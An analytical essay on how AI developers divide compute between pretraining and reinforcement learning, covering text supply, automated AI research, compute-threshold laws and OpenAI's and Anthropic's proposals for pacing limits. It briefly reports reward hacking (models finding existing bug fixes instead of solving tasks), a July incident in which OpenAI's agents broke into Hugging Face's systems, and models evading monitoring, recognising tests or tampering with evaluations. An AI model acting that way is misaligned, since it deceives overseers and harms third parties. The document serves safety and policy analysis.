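Practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones. Patel infers this possibility from Dario Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to handle longer ones, but admits he could be reading too much into it. If he is right, developers can't avoid the calendar problem by training only on short tasks.

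Narrow transfer could raise or lower RL's share. It lowers the value of each RL run, which favours pretraining. But a company that wants its model to do accounting, law and chip design may have to train on all three, which takes more RL. The share would probably rise if customers paid well for each new skill, and level off if the remaining skills were worth less than the compute and tasks needed to teach them.

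Some RL compute also teaches the model the wrong thing. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, as a top concern. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might search online for the solution or look through the project's later history for a programmer's fix, and training then reinforces the cheating.

A flawed task can waste much more than its price. If a developer pays $200 for a flawed task and uses $2,400 of compute on it, the wasted compute costs twelve times as much as the task. At those prices, if a tenth of 500,000 tasks were flawed, the wasted compute would cost $120 million. Barber and Denain report that models became less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but developers still have to revise graders many times before they can trust them.

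### A return of pretraining

Larger clusters remove one reason companies held back on pretraining in 2025. Transformer notes that companies had been short of chips in any single location as well as in total, and that training across several data centres is less efficient. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is about ten times the size of a frontier pretraining run that year, and only xAI's Colossus seemed large enough to do one at a single site. In late 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI expected the first new pretraining run of that size in 2027.

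Pretraining could start growing again without returning to its earlier pace, which may be unrealistic. Increasing pretraining a hundredfold every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, whereas doing so every three years requires it to grow about fivefold.

Limited memory can also make RL on large models more expensive. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. A developer can spread the model over several servers, but the slower connections between them make generating text more expensive. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips closely and has more than 13 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with several trillion parameters. This makes large models more practical to serve and RL on them cheaper.

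RL's share of compute falls if a developer uses more pretraining tokens and leaves the number of RL tokens unchanged. A larger model doesn't lower the share by itself, because compute in both stages is proportional to the number of active parameters. Suppose a developer splits its FLOP equally between the two stages, then increases pretraining compute tenfold by using 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The same RL rollouts would take 3.2 times as much compute, and RL's share would drop from 50% to 24%. To keep it at 50%, the developer would need 3.2 times as many RL tokens, and probably more or longer tasks to produce them.

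Cursor's project with SpaceXAI is some evidence that companies returned to large base models in 2026, and so is SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI can scale pretraining again. But outsiders don't have pretraining totals from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they can't confirm whether any of the three companies has reached 10²⁷ FLOP or whether RL grew just as fast.

### The stock of human text

Pretraining is also limited by the supply of human text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of public human text useful for training, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for removing poor text and repeating good text. Epoch AI expected developers to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained small models for unusually long.

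How much pretraining this text allows depends on the size of the model. The table applies the six-FLOP rule to 300 trillion tokens.

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the Chinchilla rule) | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 200 | 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2,000 (about what Pope's estimate implies) | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

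A developer willing to build very large models has enough text for a training run more than 200 times the size of a 2025 frontier run, but one that wants a small model, because it is cheaper to serve, has enough for less than three times the size of that 2025 run. Patel repeated to Pope a rumour that a frontier model was trained on 150 trillion tokens. If it is true, one company has already used half of the estimated stock of text.

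The shortage of text favours RL for the developer of the small model. If the developer had 10²⁷ FLOP and could put only 2.7 × 10²⁶ into pretraining on human text, 73% of the budget would remain for RL, synthetic data and other kinds of training. The developer could also make the model larger, which would raise the cost of each answer, or pretrain on images and video.

RL can also supply some of the missing text. SemiAnalysis says developers reuse rollouts from earlier models in the next model's mid-training. Meta mid-trained a recent coding model on about a trillion tokens of all kinds, and SemiAnalysis expects that OpenAI uses five to ten times as many. Even that many tokens would be small beside a pretraining run on 150 trillion, but the supply of rollouts, unlike the stock of human text, grows with every RL run.

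## If AI systems do the research, which part of the compute budget grows?

Many of the limits on pretraining and RL are research problems. A company that lacks good tasks or text needs better graders, better data and more efficient training methods. AI systems already do part of that work, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, "given enough compute". According to The Decoder, only compute limits the pace of progress in Anthropic's most extreme scenario.

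The compute goes to running the AI researchers, to the experiments they run, and to the final training runs that use what they find. These three amounts can differ greatly. The illustrative model from earlier sections has 100 billion active parameters and took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. If its developer ran 10,000 copies as researchers for 90 days, each generating 50 tokens a second around the clock, they would produce about 3.9 trillion tokens. That would take 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining.

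Now suppose each copy runs one experiment in those 90 days, a hundredth the size of the pretraining run. The experiments take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over a thousand times as much as running the copies. Even if chips generating text have only a tenth of the utilisation of chips used for training, the experiments take more than a hundred times as much chip time as the copies. Some research needs far less compute. Rewriting slow code or looking for errors in a dataset, for example, may require hardly any training.

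### Cheap researchers and scarce experiments

If AI makes research labour much cheaper, a company could buy more labour, or it could put the savings into experiments. The better choice depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which economists describe with a production function:

research output = [½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Labour includes human and AI researchers, and experiments are measured in compute. Labour and experiments both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a company can replace one with the other. When σ is near zero, the company needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of the product of labour and experiments.

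The output columns below hold experiments fixed. The last column instead assumes that the company starts by splitting its research budget equally between labour and experiments, then redivides the same budget after labour becomes ten times cheaper.

| Labour and experiments | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Experiments' share of spending once labour costs a tenth |
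|---|---|---|---|
| Poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 76% |
| In between (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | 50% |
| Good substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 30 | 9% |

If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, no amount of labour can more than double the output, so the company moves its money into experiments. If they are good substitutes, it buys many AI researchers and spends less on experiments. Either way, compute's share of total research spending grows as AI replaces people, because money that went to salaries now goes to chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of AI R&D spending as one measure of this automation.

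Research labor may be a poor substitute for compute, because nobody can be sure a training method works without training a model, and a thousand brilliant researchers would still have to share the same chips. But a better researcher might choose more informative experiments, learn more from small ones and stop failing ones sooner.

Attempts to measure σ haven't settled the matter. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025, using changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings as inconclusive. Much of the difficulty is in knowing whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If an experiment is only informative when it is at least a hundredth the size of the final run, a company with ten times the compute and ten times larger final runs can do no more experiments than before.

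Current speed-ups don't tell us much about σ. In a July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa guessed that overall R&D would go twice as fast when individual researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. In the formula above, 3.5 times the labour gives 1.6, 1.9 or 2.1 times the output, from poor substitutes to good ones. Kwa's guess fits the upper two figures better, but all three are still close together, and they differ dramatically only at the hundredfold level. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

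Kwa's note started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If work other than coding used to take half of the researchers' time, and AI can't speed it up, faster coding could at most double their output of useful code. An eightfold rise implies that other work sped up too, or that much of the new code is verbose or of little value. Kwa considers both explanations, and also that researchers may write code because they enjoy doing it with AI.

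### How much compute AI researchers use now

Anthropic has published one direct estimate. In a post of 17 September 2026, it said that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, and safety work about 6%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the figures but doesn't explain whether "AI-driven" covers only running Claude or also the experiments Claude started. If it covers only running Claude, the experiments are in the other 88%, and AI-led research uses more than 12% in total. If it covers both, running Claude takes less than 12%. That week may also be unusual, since one large training run can change the proportions.

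In the same post, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work as of August, up from under 1% in February. This is a share of work rather than compute. Claude did the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The two figures don't establish that AI-led research needs less than half its proportional share of compute, because the share of work was rising so quickly that it could have been well below 26% in July, and the two measures may define AI-led research differently.

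OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for its staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. The starting share must have been under 1%, since a 100-fold increase from 1% would take up the whole budget. If the share reached Anthropic's 12%, it started at 0.12%. Growth from such a low base can't continue at that rate for long, and OpenAI gave no compute figure for the experiments that the code was written for.

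In September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. An automated intern immediately increases the compute used to run models. Its effect on experiments depends on whether the people directing it were short of ideas, programmers or chips.

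### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

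The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate is higher than the 1.7 in a recent Anthropic model report because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This means that the growth rate of training compute didn't rise along with the rate of progress, though compute could still have been growing and contributing to progress.

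METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Most of that help was assistance to human researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR wrote that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

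Staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. Those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because they came from informal Slack polls and partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

There are good reasons to be careful with the doubling itself. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell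 exactly how much.

The redactions matter a lot for the compute question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which includes training compute in many domains, measurements of pretraining and RL, and spending on AI agents over time. Those records could show how much AI research had shifted Anthropic's compute among running agents, experiments and each stage of training, but neither the quotations nor the news reports give these numbers.

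METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithmic ideas would hold Anthropic back within 12 months. This is some evidence against the strict version of the bottleneck argument. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic was also adding compute quickly, so a company that stopped adding chips might hit a limit much sooner.

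### Can the loop sustain itself?

A doubling of the pace doesn't tell us whether AI research could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and derive a condition for it by following one turn of the loop. More capable models increase research effort, more effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next models more capable. The strength of the loop is the product of the three responses:

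loop strength = a × b × c

The term a is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, where efficiency means how little training compute it takes to reach a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues set a to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The term c is how much capability rises with efficiency, about 6.5 index points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or about 15 points for a tenfold gain. The loop sustains itself if its strength, a × b × c, exceeds 1, so b, the gain in research effort from one more index point, must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

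The estimate of b is based on a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out in February 2025, evidence that AI helped engineers was inconclusive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (0.087 in natural logarithms), so the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

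The engineers' figure is probably too high, and it covers only the human part of research. If labour counts for half of research effort and compute for the other half, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the effort, and b falls to about 4%.

A loop weaker than 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. If the number of people and experiments keeps growing at a steady rate while training compute stays fixed, long-run algorithmic progress in this model is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would be without the feedback. So METR's doubling is compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. With such a loop, progress would slow down if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

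The result also depends heavily on which measurements are used. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the efficiency of pretraining triples each year. They also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that the efficiency of training as a whole improves tenfold a year. With that figure, the threshold for b drops to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of b, and the loop would sustain itself. But if research inputs now grow fivefold a year because companies run so many AI agents, and efficiency still only triples, the threshold rises to about 23%.

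Cunningham and colleagues expect b to rise as models improve, and there are hints that it has. Anthropic's staff reported 12-fold productivity with the newest internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But the doubling rests on the same informal polls, which METR gave little weight.

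Even a loop above the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose pretraining and RL each take half the compute used to train a model, and AI systems make RL a hundred times more efficient but can't improve pretraining. The total falls by only about half, and further work on RL saves almost nothing. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% of its peak speed can at most double its speed by using the chip better.

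Better software can speed up a workload more if the workload currently uses chips inefficiently. If RL runs at 5% utilisation and pretraining at 25%, software improvements could in principle speed up RL 20-fold and pretraining only fourfold. AI systems doing the research might therefore reduce RL's share of chip-hours even if its share of the arithmetic stayed the same.

### Limits other than chips

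Factors other than compute could also hold up the loop. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligent systems might not have transformed the world by 2036. They were looking for the best case against rapid self-improvement, so their answers aren't necessarily forecasts.

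John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, thought progress could keep stalling at whatever models do worst, especially judgement and checking their own work. A model can write far more code than a person and still not make a researcher 100 times as productive. He thought each new model impresses people for a month or so before they notice its weaknesses, and that this could happen more times than we expect. If he is right, a company could run more and more AI researchers and still be limited by the time of people with good judgement.

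Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, described a future in which models excel at everything people turn into a benchmark or an environment but still struggle with real work. He considered this unlikely because RL already produces some generalisation. A company with such models would probably need more environments for each new kind of work, and its RL compute would keep growing.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, asked how far the current recipe of transformers and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip. The answer affects whether running hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI researcher even slightly better than every human would overcome any bottleneck, as many people expect. The copies might all be refining a recipe with limited room for improvement. Looking for a different recipe could mean pretraining many unfamiliar designs, which would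 shift experiments back towards pretraining.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar concern in economic terms. AI systems might become very good at improving algorithms, mathematics and code, where results are easy to check, while the abilities that customers pay for in other fields improve slowly. The research loop could then accelerate without much effect on the wider economy.

Experts were already divided before these measurements. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, records that some saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools, while others took seriously the chance of a dramatic acceleration. METR's findings make the first view harder to defend in Anthropic's case, but they don't show how far the acceleration can go.

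### Forecasts of the whole budget

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives shares of all compute at a company that automates its research, whereas Anthropic's 12% is a share of R&D compute. Training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the same proportion held in July, AI-driven research used about 8% of the company's total compute.

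| Use | AI 2027's forecast | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 35% | no figure |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | no figure |
| Running AI researchers | 5 to 10% | about 8%, if the 12% covers only this |
| Final training, serving customers and anything else | 35 to 40% | 27 to 34% for serving alone |

The forecast holds up fairly well so far. If final runs took a tenth of Anthropic's R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, they would add about 7% of the total to the last row, bringing it to 34–41%. But there are no figures to test the two largest parts of the forecast, experiments and synthetic data. Anthropic also reached the forecast's share of compute for AI researchers while people still directed the work, so that share could go higher if Claude took over more of it.

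Experiments and synthetic data add up to 55% in AI 2027's forecast. SemiAnalysis gives the same share for post-training and RL at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the match is a coincidence because the categories differ. SemiAnalysis' category includes the final RL runs, and AI 2027's experiments could be for pretraining as well as RL.

The size of the whole budget may change more than the way it's divided. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as another feedback loop. thezvi reads Anthropic's offering document as making "closing the loop" on AI research the company's core business plan. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. With that much computing, it could spend much more on experiments and still do larger final runs.

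Larger final runs may even be necessary to benefit from new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. For pretraining, efficiency improved by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. If new discoveries follow that pattern, AI systems doing research could find methods that bring little benefit until the company trains a bigger model. The company would then put the savings from better algorithms back into training compute.

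The split of that compute between pretraining and RL depends on which research the AI systems do well. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as getting better performance out of an existing model, than with new architectures. They also suggest that AI could help design RL environments, whereas better filtering of pretraining data looks like a one-time gain. Both points favour RL, at least at first, because a larger supply of good tasks would ease one of the main limits on how much RL is worth doing. By contrast, making RL more efficient wouldn't change the best split with logarithmic returns.

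## How do rules and voluntary limits on training affect the split?

Several laws place extra duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a threshold. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But if RL adds a lot of ability for little compute, a strong model can stay below the threshold. Lawmakers also have to decide which training stages count toward the threshold, and developers may move compute into the stages that don't.

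### Which compute the laws count

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as counting towards the total. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers similarly count the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including RL and the generation of training data, but exclude experiments that contributed nothing to the model.

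The guidelines also cover companies that build on someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, which equals a quarter of the combined total. Cursor's 85% share for Composer 2.5 is far above that threshold, while a modification with R1's 5% share would be well below it.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or specialist models whose skills a developer distils into a student, so much of the RL behind a model like DeepSeek-V4 might not count towards the student's total. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier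 model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

The illustrative model from earlier sections, with 100 billion active parameters, is almost exactly at the EU threshold. Each row of the table adds one more kind of compute to the total.

| What the developer counts | Running total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.00 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also updating the weights during RL | 9.77 × 10²⁴ | No |
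| Also generating the rollouts | 1.002 × 10²⁵ | Yes, barely |
| Also writing 5 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining | 1.102 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The Commission's approach leads to the last row. California's wording leads to the third, but this model would be far below California's threshold, which is ten times the Commission's.

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, he said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes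 it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The disclosure gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show how much compute any one model took or how it was split between pretraining and RL.

A threshold for a single model also doesn't cover most of a company's compute. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At $2.50 per H100-hour and 20% utilisation, that would buy about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would account for about 6% of the total.

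### How a limit changes the best split

Even a limit that counts every stage can push a developer towards RL. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, RL's best share was 20% of the chip-hours, or 8% of the FLOP, when chip-hours were scarce. If a developer wants to stay under a FLOP threshold, FLOP are scarce instead, and the best split gives RL 20% of the FLOP, which takes 43% of the chip-hours.

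A limit on pretraining alone has a much stronger effect. Suppose a developer splits 10²⁶ FLOP in the best proportion, 80% to pretraining and 20% to RL, and a rule then freezes pretraining at that level. If the budget grows fourfold over the next year, all the new compute has to go to RL, and RL's share rises to 80%.

The limit would still slow progress. In that example, tenfold more pretraining added 12 points to a test score and tenfold more RL added 3, so the bigger budget would add 3.6 points with the limit and 9 without it. If RL were as productive as pretraining and started with half the compute, the bigger budget would add 10 points with the limit and 14 without it. A pretraining limit is therefore less effective when the returns to RL are higher.

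### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on how well a base model predicts text, whatever compute it took. He set out the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published a measurement that companies usually keep secret, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is:

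loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. OpenAI measured all its models on code from its internal codebase that it had held out of training.

Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL as ways of drawing it out. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70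 and 0.68, and says that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them.

His second worry is that AI could make pretraining advance much faster. Deep learning researchers have a history of overlooking simple ideas for years, so he thinks models could produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, much as they did in mathematics. He doubts that research on monitoring and alignment would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

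The published losses fell slowly for years and then quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to the start of Pachocki's window in under five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

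Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-running research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data. OpenAI also switched to a different tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the chart could understate the improvement after GPT-4.

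As thezvi points out, pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception. Loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3, which supports SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining.

Comparing companies is harder because they use different tokenisers and test data. Microsoft was able to compare its model with OpenAI's, with OpenAI's permission, because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser and could test its model on the same code. Its MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Microsoft AI's chief executive Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a tokeniser divides the text.

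Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty and three others. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, such as written reasoning. It also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and the level of that floor is unknown. A limit would be hardest to set near the floor, when it would matter most, because a small drop in loss there could mean a large jump in ability.

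### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. The curve runs from Claude 1 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

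Kaplan's main objection is that RL can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
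| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, but its loss was only 0.002 lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", according to a remark quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

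These figures also fit SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model, since the three losses are almost the same. But they don't show how much of the 22 points came from RL itself and how much from the longer answers that reasoning models write.

Developers could also game a limit on loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that can never output the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to some tokens in the test data, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its tokeniser or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, because the company might have legitimate reasons for doing so.

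Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining could lead companies to apply more RL to smaller base models. This effect would grow as pretraining becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after one year the developer in the earlier example could reach the permitted loss with a third of the compute, and RL's share would rise to 93% instead of 80%.

Kaplan considers RL on a small base riskier because a flawed environment can directly teach a model to chase its score or develop goals its developer didn't intend. He cites Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, on which lower is better. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the larger models did better. This is fairly weak evidence that RL on a small base is dangerous, because the four models may differ in more than the size of their pretraining,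 and Kaplan notes that more capable models are better at recognising when someone is testing them.

Kaplan also concedes part of Pachocki's case. A stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Heavy pretraining could therefore weaken one of the main ways of monitoring models. Kaplan thinks companies could still catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if they make the monitoring models stronger as the main models grow.

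Instead of a single limit on loss, he proposes to measure three things:

- the capabilities of the finished model, using an index such as Epoch's
- the model's ability to evade monitoring, using direct tests
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Companies would also wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Measuring the finished model favours neither training stage, because a gain counts the same whether it came from pretraining or RL. But a company gets the result only after it has paid for the training, whereas it can track loss throughout pretraining. Capability tests also become less useful as models outgrow them, which is one of Pachocki's reasons for preferring loss.

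### Would a limit on loss still be worth having?

Larsen and colleagues, who work on the AI Futures Project, think so. They accept that post-training would continue, and find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably find ways to build smarter systems despite the limit. They think this makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, because it would still slow development and companies could add to it later.

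Their bigger concern is that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If someone leaked the methods, or a company abandoned the limit, capabilities could jump quickly. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms. Chess experiments suggest that RL improves a model less when its pretraining is weaker, which is another reason to expect some slowdown.

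A broader limit would cover all compute that a company uses to make its models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would work even if companies relabelled their projects. They would rather include too much than too little, but they leave companies free to use compute for safety research and for serving customers. A company couldn't escape such a limit by moving compute from pretraining to RL. Some projects would be hard to classify, such as RL that makes a model both safer and more useful.

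### Which stages companies paused in 2026

In August, OpenAI paused deployment-focused RL training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned RL run for longer, until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported in the same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. RL is an obvious stage to pause after a security failure because the model runs programs and uses tools during training, so it can do damage before it is released, whereas a model in pretraining only predicts text.

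Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next flagship model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he denied any link to a safety incident. He said the company wanted stronger security and better alignment before it trained the next generation, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research runs continued, and he expected them to make up for some of the lost progress.

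Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights against theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the two announcements as describing the same delay, and points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one. It accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in the offering document would carry legal risk.

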